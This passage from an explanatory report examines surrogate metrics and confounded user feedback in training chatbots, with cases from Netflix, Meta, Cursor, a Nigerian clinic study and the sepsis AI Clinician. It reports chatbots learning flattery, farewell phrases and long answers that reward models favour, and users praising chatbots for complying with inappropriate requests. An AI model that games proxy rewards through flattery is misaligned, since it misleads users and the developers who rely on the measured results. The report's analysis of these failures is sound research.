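|---|---|---|---|
| Returned in week one | 60% | 64% | 64% |
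| Renewed, if they returned | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| Renewed, if they did not | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| Renewed, all users | 50% | 52% | 49% |

The true effect is a loss of one point. The error comes from assuming that a returning user is worth as much as before. In the past data, people mostly returned because the chatbot had been useful. The experiment measured retention correctly, and a larger one would only have made the developer more confident of the two-point gain.

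A developer who allowed for a leftover difference of up to three points would have put the effect between −1 and +5 and known that even its direction was uncertain. Checking a sample of replies for mistakes would have been better, because it would have measured the harm within the first week.

### How surrogates compare with long-run results

The Riverside result is more favourable than the wider evidence. Across nine long-running randomized trials in development economics, surrogate indices underestimated positive long-term effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because they did not capture some of the ways the programs worked. The surrogate estimates had standard errors about half as large as those of estimates from the actual long-run outcomes. Indices whose models predicted outcomes more accurately in the historical data showed no sign of being less biased,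 so accurate prediction is weak evidence of a good surrogate.

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared a surrogate index based on 14 days of data with results measured over 63 days. They report that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time across 200 Netflix experiments with personalization algorithms, which tested 1,098 new versions in all.

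The 95% agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because about 79% of the versions had no significant effect over 63 days, and a rule that never found an effect would have agreed 79% of the time. The 95% also appears slightly too high. The index found no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of them.

The launch decisions are more informative. Of the versions Netflix would have launched using the index, 79% also showed a significant benefit over 63 days. Those launches would have included 65% of all the versions with a significant 63-day benefit, and none that were significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements is acceptable, because Netflix could make up for it by running about 53% more experiments, and two-week experiments could make room for far more than that.

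However, the test was fairly easy because the surrogate was the same measure as the outcome, taken over 14 days that also counted towards the 63-day average. Two months is also short for a developer who cares about yearly renewals.

Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought effects rarely change direction over time. Microsoft once looked for experiments in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction, and found none. The known exceptions mostly involve pricing, aggressive charging in games, and the quality of what users see.

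| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality checks from its ranking | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | Fewer return visits |

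Flattery changes the quality of what a chatbot's users read, so it is more like these exceptions than like an ordinary product change. The evidence that reversals are rare is also unsystematic. Long experiments are expensive, and teams usually stop a change early if it looks clearly bad, so nobody learns what its long-term effect would have been.

### Learning from past experiments instead of past users

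The simplest way to find a surrogate is to see which early behaviour predicts the late outcome among past users, but the two can share a cause. People with more free time, for example, use a product more in the first week and also stay longer, even if the early use doesn't make them stay. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, in which non-experimental methods often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes in the wrong direction.

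Past experiments offer a way around this, because chance decided who received each change. For every experiment that ran long enough, an analyst can calculate the effect on a possible surrogate and the effect on the late outcome. In a good surrogate, the two rise and fall together from one experiment to the next. Suppose the chatbot's developer had followed four earlier changes until renewal:

| Past change | Return in week one | Tasks finished | Renewals |
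|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder emails | +10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Flattering tone | +4 points | −2 points | −1 point |
| Faster replies | +3 points | +2 points | +1 point |
| More accurate answers | +1 point | +5 points | +2 points |

The changes that most increased week-one return either did not affect renewals or reduced them, even though users who return in week one may well be the most likely to renew. Finished tasks are a better indicator of how a change will affect renewals.

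A surrogate that tracks the outcome may still be too noisy to use. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a surrogate as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the late outcome:

quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, noise is the variance of the measurement error, and signal is the variance of the surrogate's true effects across experiments. Suppose that in a small experiment, finished tasks have an r of 0.9 but eight times as much noise as signal, which gives a quality of 0.30. The number of messages sent has an r of 0.6 but 1.25 times as much noise as signal, which gives a quality of 0.40, so it is the better surrogate. With 16 times as many users, the noise shrinks to a sixteenth,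 and finished tasks become the better surrogate, with a quality of 0.73 compared with 0.58 for messages. Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 experiments with a recommendation system.

Chance can reintroduce confounding even when users are assigned to groups at random. If one group happens to get more people with free time, both early use and late retention will be higher in that group. Across many small experiments, the two measured effects will be correlated even if none of the changes did anything. Analysts can see the problem by randomly reshuffling the group labels, which removes any true effect but leaves the measured effects strongly correlated. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then estimate the effect on the early measure from one half and the effect on the late outcome from the other.

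Another approach is to estimate the shared noise and remove it. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024) shows that this can work even when every experiment is noisy, as long as there are enough of them. Netflix used these methods to build a new surrogate for engagement. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that the company compared the new surrogate with the old one on 123 past experiments, adopted it, and had since calculated it for 257 experiments.

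Few organizations have that many long experiments. Those that do still have to assume that the next change will resemble the earlier ones, and a surrogate can stop working once people try to improve it directly. One workshop participant described a team that knows seven-day engagement has predicted 60-day engagement, and so starts sending users a notification every seven days. If none of the chatbot developer's past experiments had involved flattery, they could not have shown its harm. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. A developer can run one by keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a year after launch.

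### AI-assisted care plans at two Nigerian clinics

Expert ratings are surrogates too when they stand in for patients' health. AI Consult improved the ratings of clinicians' notes in its 2026 trial, but the trial did not establish that AI Consult reduced treatment failures. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, by Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, compares several such measures for the same patients.

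From January to May 2025, 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano wrote two care plans for each of 660 patients, one before and one after receiving feedback from a language model. Nobody carried out these plans. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated each patient, then rated the two plans blind.

The workers said the feedback helped them provide better care for 95% of patients, and they changed prescriptions for 54%, diagnoses for 41% and test orders for 33%. Three academic physicians who worked from the written records also preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had met the patients saw much less improvement.

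| Plans with any treatment error | Before AI feedback | Change after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic reviewers, 59 patients | 63% | −16 points |
| On-site physicians, same 59 patients | 93% | −4 points |
| On-site physicians, 450 patients | 64% | −1 point |

Chance could explain both of the on-site physicians' results. They did find slightly fewer plans with missing medication (down 2.5 points from 38%) or missing care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%), but also more tests unlikely to be useful. The researchers had picked the 59 patients because the on-site physician saw serious harm in the first plan or a large difference between the two plans, so these patients were not typical.

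Laboratory results also showed little gain. The researchers checked the workers' decisions by offering tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests for people who turned out not to have malaria (48% of patients, down from 52%). But they ordered more unneeded tests for urinary infection (11%, up from 7%) and anemia (13%, up from 8%). The feedback led to 15 additional urine tests and 27 additional anemia tests, and only one of each was positive. Neither missed cases nor wrong treatments for the three conditions fell significantly.

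A manual review suggested that the two sets of physicians disagreed mainly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The feedback led workers to change these patients' plans, although the researchers had told the model that hypertension was a low priority. The academic reviewers, who had more training, may have judged the long-term risks better, or the on-site physicians may have learned from talking to the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work. No patient received either plan, so the study cannot show which group was right. A developer could have reported a large improvement or almost none, depending on which physicians did the rating.

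Abaluck and colleagues also examined whether the workers filtered out bad advice. The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Measured against the on-site physician's own plan, 53% of the suggestions would have brought the worker's plan closer and 35% would have moved it further away, while the rest were unclear. GPT-5 did this sorting and also judged which suggestions the workers had followed. The published counts imply these rates:

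| Type of suggestion | Followed, if it moved the plan closer | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| Questions and examination | 24% | 23% |
| All | 37% | 34% |

Abaluck and colleagues conclude that workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out helpful suggestions. The bottom row supports this, but that overall result partly reflects the mix of suggestions. Many of the helpful ones were to ask more questions or examine further, which workers seldom did whether or not it helped. They were much more selective about prescriptions and advice. They were hardly selective about tests, which fits the extra negative lab results.

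Missing information explains only part of the model's bad advice. When the researchers gave it the on-site physician's description of the patient instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. For every 100 patients, the workers had followed about 74 suggestions that brought their plans closer to the physician's and 44 that moved them further away.

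## How a reward model learns who the user is instead of how good the response was

At the two Nigerian clinics, the measured benefit of AI feedback depended on which physicians rated the care plans. Chatbot developers face the same problem on a larger scale when they train a reward model on ordinary users' reactions. A thumbs-up depends partly on the answer and partly on the user, because some users approve of almost everything and others of very little. If these two groups also tend to receive different kinds of answers, user type is a confounder, and the reward model can score an answer too high because the people who received it rate generously.

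Suppose 1,000 beginners and 1,000 experts each ask a chatbot one question and say whether they approve of the answer. Most of the experts, but few of the beginners, have turned on a profile setting that requests detailed answers. The numbers are invented.

| | Short answers approved | Detailed answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 720 of 900 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |
| Experts | 40 of 100 (40%) | 405 of 900 (45%) |
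| All users | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | 490 of 1,000 (49%) |

A detailed answer raises approval by five percentage points in both groups. Across the whole log, detailed answers get 27 points less approval than short ones, because nine tenths of the detailed answers went to experts, who give less approval overall.

A reward model trained on this log with only the answer as input learns the bottom row. Adding the prompt helps only to the extent that the prompt reveals who is asking. Suppose experts use technical language in 80% of their prompts and beginners in 20%. Among technical prompts, users approve of 341 of 740 detailed answers (46%) and 176 of 260 short ones (68%). The gap is the same size among non-technical prompts.

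| Inputs to the reward model | Apparent effect of detail on approval |
|---|---|
| Answer | −27 points |
| Answer and prompt | −22 points |
| Answer, prompt and user type | +5 points |

If the chatbot had read only the prompt, adjusting for the whole prompt would remove the confounding, given overlap. Here the confounding comes from the profile setting, which the chatbot reads and the reward model doesn't. A memory of earlier chats, or a menu from which users pick a model, can have the same effect.

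The usual check on held-out data would not expose the error. A reward model that always scores short answers higher has an AUC of 0.64 on this log, well above chance. One that uses only user type reaches 0.692. Adding the true benefit of detail raises that to just 0.697, so almost all the available accuracy comes from user type.

### Asking one user to compare two answers

Pairwise comparisons remove part of this problem, because anything a user adds to both rewards cancels. If g is a user's generosity, an amount added to the reward of every answer, the preference formula given earlier becomes

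Pr(user prefers y to y′) = σ([r(x, y) + g] − [r(x, y′) + g]) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

The developer therefore doesn't need to know g. In the invented log, if the log-odds of approval serve as the reward, a beginner shown both answers would prefer the detailed one 59% of the time and an expert 55%. A reward model trained on those choices would favour detail whichever group made most of them. With a single rating, there is no second score to subtract, so g remains in the probability of approval, σ(r(x, y) + g).

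The cancellation requires the same person to judge both answers. Developers who have only single ratings may be tempted to pair an approved answer from one user with a rejected answer from another. If they did this at random in the invented log, the short answer would be the approved one in 77% of the pairs that differ in length. The training data would keep all the confounding of single ratings, even though it would look like comparisons.

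Differences in what users *want* do not cancel out, even when each user compares both answers. The same answer deserves a different reward for different users, and a reward model that has no information about the user has to combine those rewards somehow. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer answer A, while the other 40% find A useless and badly need answer B. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward, even though giving everyone B might do much more good.

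*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that, when such differences are hidden, standard pairwise training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that users prefer an answer to the alternatives. The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer includes. Suppose the 60% rank three answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A, so everyone ranks C below B. With only A and B in the data, A wins. Adding C makes B win, because B beats A 40% of the time and C always, an average of 70%, while A beats each alternative 60% of the time.

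One response is to have the reward model produce a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues that this still loses information about which preferences belong to the same person, because it averages over users separately for each answer. Such a model can learn that half of users like blunt answers and half like jokes, but not whether they are the same half. A log that links each person's ratings under a pseudonym would preserve that information and let an analyst compare individual ratings from the same person.

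### When the prompt goes with the user's aim

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much harm it can do when users with different aims also have different prompts. They used preference data with two kinds of prompts, one collected to study helpfulness and the other to study harmlessness. For each pair of responses, they needed to know which one a user would choose if seeking helpfulness and which if seeking harmlessness. People had usually judged a pair by only one standard, so the researchers took the missing judgments from labels created for *Distributional Preference Learning*.

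They then gave each simulated user one of the two aims. A parameter set how often the aim matched the type of prompt. At one extreme the two were unrelated, and at the other they always matched, so that everyone with a helpfulness prompt wanted helpfulness, and likewise for harmlessness. They tested whether a reward model could still predict choices in mismatched cases, such as when a user wanted a helpful answer to a prompt from the harmlessness set.

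When prompt type and aim always matched in training, accuracy on mismatched cases fell below 55%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a failure of overlap, because the training data contained no mismatched cases. With a 90% match, 10,000 examples would include about 1,000 mismatched ones to learn from.

The researchers also tried two changes to the model's design. The first gives each aim its own *head*, a final layer that turns a shared internal summary of the text into a score. Separate heads allow the same response to score well for one aim and badly for another, but each head still learns mostly from its own type of prompt. The second adds adversarial training, in which another network is trained to predict the user's aim from the shared summary and the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail. The heads then have to rely more on features that both types of prompt share.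 Adversarial training made the reward model more robust, but it cannot replace missing comparisons, and it may discard useful information if the type of prompt does change what makes a good response.

A bigger obstacle to using these methods is that real logs rarely record the user's aim, which the experiment supplied. A developer could guess the aim from the prompt, but the guess would then match the prompt by construction, and accuracy was worst when the two matched. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions instead of relying on observational data alone. For example, a developer could ask people with a known aim to compare responses to prompts they would not have written themselves.

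### What Meta's reward models picked up

Reports from Meta describe these problems in real products. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) explains how developers of the Meta AI assistant chose a reaction to train on. They checked which first-day reactions were associated with still using the assistant between days 8 and 14. A thumbs-up ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying, and a thumbs-down ratio ten points higher with 7% lower odds. "Love" reactions were more strongly associated with staying than thumbs-up reactions were, so the developers made them the main signal.

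User type could produce that link, because people who are cheerful or already like Meta's apps may give more Love reactions and also come back more often, whatever the assistant writes. The developers also noticed that Love reactions tended to go to encouraging and positive responses. This may be because of the responses themselves, because those responses occur in conversations where people want encouragement, or both.

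*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained one kind of reward model on annotators' comparisons of two replies to the same conversation. It trained another kind, called user signal models, on single reactions in live use to predict, for example, whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes.

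The user signal models went wrong in several ways:

- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. A model could therefore predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.
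- Users often gave a thumbs-up as they were leaving, when flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common, so the models rewarded those.
- Users seldom reacted to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer it made possible. The models therefore favoured long answers over asking what the user meant.

The first two are confounding by the kind of conversation and by the user's mood. The farewell problem also involves text features that tend to occur together, and the last one credits an outcome to the wrong reply. Nie and colleagues do not quantify each bias, and they base the list partly on a small study. Still, all four have a plausible mechanism, and the team had a commercial reason to want these signals to work. It ended up using two of the signals, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation, only to help choose training examples.

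Annotators' comparisons avoid some of these problems because two replies to the same message share the user's earlier mood and the kind of conversation. But a reward model trained on these comparisons gives scores that are comparable only within a prompt. Nie and colleagues discovered this when they tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, so role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have. The researchers switched to selecting prompts where several replies received very different scores.

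### The failure of version 12

Meta tested each new version by randomly assigning it to some users for a week. Engagement breadth was the average share of periods in which a user was active, and engagement depth was the amount of activity among active users. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%. Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%.

Before that, the reward models had given conflicting results. One, trained on conversations with ordinary users, scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far above the usual 50–65%. Another, trained on conversations with Meta's staff and contractors, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chatbot to produce kinds of replies that the first reward model scored unreliably. They now treat a large gap between the two models'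 win rates as a warning and try to keep win rates below 65%.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that the reward model had learned patterns peculiar to its training data. They cite version 12 as a reason not to train directly on user signals, but they don't show that any of the four biases caused its failure, so the evidence doesn't establish that user type was to blame. Emoji use also jumped around that time, though it was already high in the successful version 11. The episode does show that a reward model can strongly favor a chatbot that people use no more than before, and that a randomized test can reveal this within a week.

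The depth measure includes only people who were active, so if a new version attracts more occasional users, average activity can fall even if nobody does less. That probably doesn't explain the result for version 12, since breadth hardly changed, but it could distort the results for versions that changed breadth a lot.

### Who reacts, and to what

So far, every user in the invented log has given a rating. In practice, most users give no rating, and those who do are not typical. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people type into the conversation, such as praise or a correction, in two public collections of chatbot logs. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

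Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both LMSYS, a collection from a site where people test chatbots, and WildChat, which has more everyday tasks. Users tended to praise the chatbot for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, prompts that led to praise also had the lowest quality scores, and many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules. In WildChat, prompts that led to praise had the highest quality scores. Praise can therefore mean that the answer was good in one collection and that the chatbot broke its rules in another. These findings are tentative because Liu and colleagues used a language model to find the praise, and it agreed with their own labels of positive, negative or no feedback only 55% of the time.

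Developers have tried to filter out unreliable users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes training a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions from the public. The developers dropped a user's feedback if it disagreed too often with the predictions of a model trained on other data. This filter can remove pranksters, but it also removes people who honestly want something different from the majority. If most raters in the invented log were beginners, the filter would tend to discard the experts' feedback.

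### Splitting silence into satisfied and dissatisfied

Some reactions have no negative form. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have been disappointed or may simply have had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for learning from such data. It assumes that

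copied = liked × reacted

where each term is 1 or 0. "Reacted" here means that the user was disposed to copy a good answer. A copied answer must have been liked, while an answer that nobody copied could belong to any of three groups: liked by someone not disposed to react, disliked by someone disposed to react, or disliked by someone not disposed to react.

ImplicitRM trains two networks, one to predict whether a user likes a response and one to predict whether the user reacts to it. It uses their current predictions to estimate the probability that each silent case belongs to each group, retrains both networks with those estimates as weights, and repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities equal the true ones.

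That condition assumes away the hard part. The proof takes liking and reacting to be independent once the text is known, so the chance that a user copies an answer is the chance of liking it multiplied by the chance of reacting. The log reveals only the product. Suppose users copy 20% of a certain kind of answer:

| Liked the answer | Would copy an answer they liked | Copied | Silent users who liked it |
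|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 25% | 80% | 20% | 6% |

All three rows fit the log equally well, yet silence mostly means satisfaction in the first and almost always means dissatisfaction in the last.

The liking network and the reacting network could exchange their predictions without changing the fit to the data, because the two predictions are multiplied together and their order does not matter. In ImplicitRM, both networks also have the same design and take the same summary of the text as input. Which one ends up representing liking therefore depends on how training starts, or on an assumption from outside the log, such as that a particular feature affects reacting but not liking.

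Published tests of ImplicitRM are encouraging but inconclusive. Wang and colleagues started with three datasets in which every answer had a quality label, then simulated users who revealed only some of these labels. ImplicitRM's predictions explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels (R²), compared with 12%, 15% and 55% when the researchers treated all missing feedback as dislike. ImplicitRM also beat more than a dozen other methods on this measure.

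The simulated users always reacted to answers they liked and reacted half the time to answers they disliked. The researchers hid or revealed positive reactions at random to set how many were visible, so a liked answer to a factual question was as likely to get a visible reaction as a liked reply in casual chat. Real users copy facts far more than small talk, and this difference is the problem that motivates the method. When every liked answer has the same chance of a visible reaction, treating silence as dislike makes all the predictions too low by the same factor, but they can still rank the answers correctly. A test on real reactions from users whose satisfaction the researchers had measured separately would be much more informative.

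Randomizing how easy it is to react can still leave the share of satisfied users very uncertain. Suppose a developer makes the copy button more prominent for a random half of users, and copying rises from 20% to 30%. If the button doesn't change how much people like the answers, it made them 1.5 times as likely to react. But the share who liked the answers could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. To find out, the developer has to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied and get nearly all of them to reply.

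### Two counts and three unknowns

Thumbs-down buttons add a second count, but also a further unknown, because satisfied and dissatisfied users can have different chances of reacting. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, set out the problem. Let q be the share of users who were satisfied, U the number of thumbs-up and D the number of thumbs-down. If dissatisfied users are κ times as likely to react as satisfied ones, the relation between them is

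q / (1 − q) = κ × U / D

Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down. If all users are equally likely to react, 33% were satisfied. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to react, the figure is 50%, and if they are four times as likely, it is 67%. We can't tell from the two counts alone which figure is right.

Morandi and Viswanathan make up for the missing information with assumptions about how people use the feedback buttons. Their Bayesian model uses priors that about 7% of satisfied users react and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to react, both with fairly wide margins. It groups conversations by topic, lets reaction rates vary between topics, and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback.

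They tested it on AI-written answers that GPT-4 had already rated, with simulated users who reacted more often when dissatisfied:

| Estimate of satisfactory answers | Result |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
| Share of thumbs that were up | 26.2% |
| Weighting by each topic's reaction rate | 37.9% |
| Bayesian model | 54.8% (95% interval 37.6% to 72.0%) |

Weighting by topic helped only a little because it corrects for differences in feedback rates between topics, while most of the bias came from unhappy users reacting more within each topic. Across simulations with different strengths of bias, the Bayesian model was off by 4 to 13 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to react, the model corrected for a bias that wasn't there and was off by 12.5 points, while the raw share of thumbs-up was off by only 2.5.

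The assumptions also suited the simulation, in which satisfied users' reaction rates were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, with an average of 7%, the same number that the model started from. Real developers would have to get their numbers elsewhere. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the feedback dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of users are satisfied, and argue that this isn't circular because the margins are wide. But the central estimate then always equals the assumed 50%, whatever the counts are. With 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, for example, the assumption gives κ = 2, and putting that into the formula gives a satisfaction rate of 50%. The wide margins allow for the assumption being wrong, but they add no information about the actual rate.

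A small random sample is a better source. The Bayesian model's interval extends about 17 points either side of its estimate. If reviewers could reliably tell whether an answer was satisfactory, they could match that by rating about 30 randomly chosen conversations, and rating 400 would narrow the interval to about five points either side. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend such a labelled sample as a check on their method. But reviewers may judge differently from users, so asking the users themselves is better if enough of them will answer.

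A developer who only wants to know which of two versions is better may not need to know κ. Suppose a randomized test gives each version 1,000 conversations. The old version gets 50 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, and the new one gets 60 and 90. If κ is the same for both, it cancels when the developer divides one version's odds of satisfaction by the other's, and the odds are a third higher with the new version. Satisfaction rises by about seven percentage points if κ is 1 and six if κ is 4. Random assignment balances the types of user, but it doesn't guarantee that κ is the same for both versions. If the new version ended every chat with a warm goodbye, more of the satisfied users might press the button, and the version would look better even if it satisfied no more users than the old one.

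## What happens when a language model is trained on confounded outcomes

Confounding in the reward affects users only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Whether it does depends on what the training procedure compares each response's score with.

### Which training methods cancel an offset

In the invented log of beginners and experts, a detailed answer raises approval by five percentage points in both groups, but most detailed answers went to experts, who approve of fewer answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate the logged answers and weights each one by its outcome, 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The 1,000 short answers have a total weight of 760, and the 1,000 detailed ones have a total weight of 490. A model that can't tell beginners from experts will write short answers 61% of the time, up from 50% in the log, even though short answers are less likely to be approved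 in both groups.

Subtracting the overall approval rate of 62.5% from every outcome doesn't help, because the totals become +135 for short answers and −135 for detailed ones. Subtracting each group's own average (80.5% for beginners, 44.5% for experts) gives −9 for short answers and +9 for detailed ones. That is the right direction, but the developer has to know which users are beginners and which are experts.

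There is a way to cancel the offset without knowing the user type. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the developer scores each against their average. If g is whatever the user or prompt adds to every score, and r̄ is the average without it, then

(rᵢ + g) − (r̄ + g) = rᵢ − r̄

Preference pairs on one prompt cancel g in the same way, but a fixed passing score does not. Suppose two responses deserve scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and the developer trains on every response that scores above 0.7. If a generous user adds 0.3 to each, both pass, and if a harsh user subtracts 0.3 from each, both fail. The model learns nothing about which response is better, and it copies whatever generous users tend to receive.

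| Training method | What a response is credited with | Shared offset g |
|---|---|---|
| Several responses to one prompt, scored against their average | Its score minus the average score | Cancels |
| Preference pair on one prompt | The difference between two scores | Cancels |
| Fresh responses weighted by raw reward | r + g | Cancels on average but adds noise |
| Responses that pass a fixed score | Whether r + g is high enough | Remains |
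| Logged responses weighted by raw outcome | r + g | Remains |

The third method is the basis of Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits as programmers type. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the update follows the average of R · ∇ log π(response | prompt), where R is the reward and π is the model's probability of writing the response. For a given prompt, adding the same amount to every response's reward doesn't change that average, because the probabilities must sum to one. This works only for responses drawn from the model being updated, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

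In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion has a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. A programmer's general reluctance to accept suggestions does not cancel out when comparing these options, because it lowers the expected reward for showing a suggestion but not for showing nothing. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. This gave about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions that people would have rejected.

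When training compares several responses to one prompt, only the response that the user received has a real outcome, so a reward model has to score the others. If that reward model was trained on the log of beginners and experts with only the answer as input, it scores short answers at 76% and detailed ones at 49%. Subtracting the average score doesn't remove this 27-point gap, because the error is in the difference between the responses.

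### Why more logged data does not help

Researchers call a simple version of this problem a *confounded bandit*. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees the reward for that action alone. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write out the two averages that a learner can confuse. In this report's notation they are

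E[Y | X, A = a] = Σᵤ E[Y | X, a, u] · Pr(u | X, a)

E[Y(a) | X] = Σᵤ E[Y | X, a, u] · Pr(u | X)

The two averages differ only in their weights. The first uses the mix of users who received the action, and the second the mix of all users. For short answers, the first is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% and the second is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. For detailed answers, the averages are 49% and 65%. A learner that picks the action with the best logged average therefore chooses short answers and gets five fewer approvals per 100 users than it would with detailed answers.

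A million more records would only bring its estimates closer to 76% and 49%. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly reject the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem. But a small bias can be harmless. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) gives an example with two actions worth 0 and 0.5, in which the second still looks better even if the log slightly overrates the first. In the chatbot log, the bias of 32 points is much larger than the true difference of five.

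What people would have done without seeing an AI's output can reveal part of the confounder. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier regardless of it, while poor patients take it only if a doctor prescribes it. Estimating the treatment's effect separately for each group removes the confounding by wealth. A provisional decision recorded before the person sees the output can serve the same purpose.

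### A policy for treating sepsis

*Offline reinforcement learning* extends this kind of learning to sequences of decisions, using a log and no new experiments. Its best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018). The system recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers used data from 17,083 intensive-care admissions, classified each patient's condition every four hours as one of 750 states, and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death. On records from 128 other hospitals, they estimated the value of the learned policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy.

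As the review *Precision medicine in sepsis* points out, that last result does not show that following the model improves outcomes.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already reported that policies learned for the same task tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Three of the AI Clinician's creators contributed to that paper. In the records, the sickest patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died. There were almost no examples of withholding that treatment, so the algorithm rated the untested option higher. One method also valued a learned policy at about 70, although a value of 50 would have meant that every patient survived.

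Critics led by Jeter noted that a policy of never giving either treatment often scored higher than the doctors did. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the scoring method discards everyone who received treatment, so it scores the never-treat policy on the healthiest patients. They added that their own policy could not have this bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. In making the first point, they concede that a policy can score well because its patients were healthier, not because its treatment was better. The second point rules out a simple bias towards doing nothing, but not other kinds of confounding. They also stressed that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was nowhere near ready for patients.

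In *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), Ji, Oberst and colleagues rebuilt the policy and examined individual recommendations. In one state, where most readings were normal, doctors most often gave 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen in only 6 of 632 cases. Chance could easily produce such a preference. If the true death rate were 10%, six patients would all survive about half the time, and a search through 25 actions in each of 750 states will find many that look good by luck.

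Like the original, the rebuilt study also excluded patients who died soon after doctors stopped their vasopressors, because these patients had probably moved to comfort care. This rule drops deaths that followed stopping the drug but keeps the survivors, which makes stopping look safer than it was.

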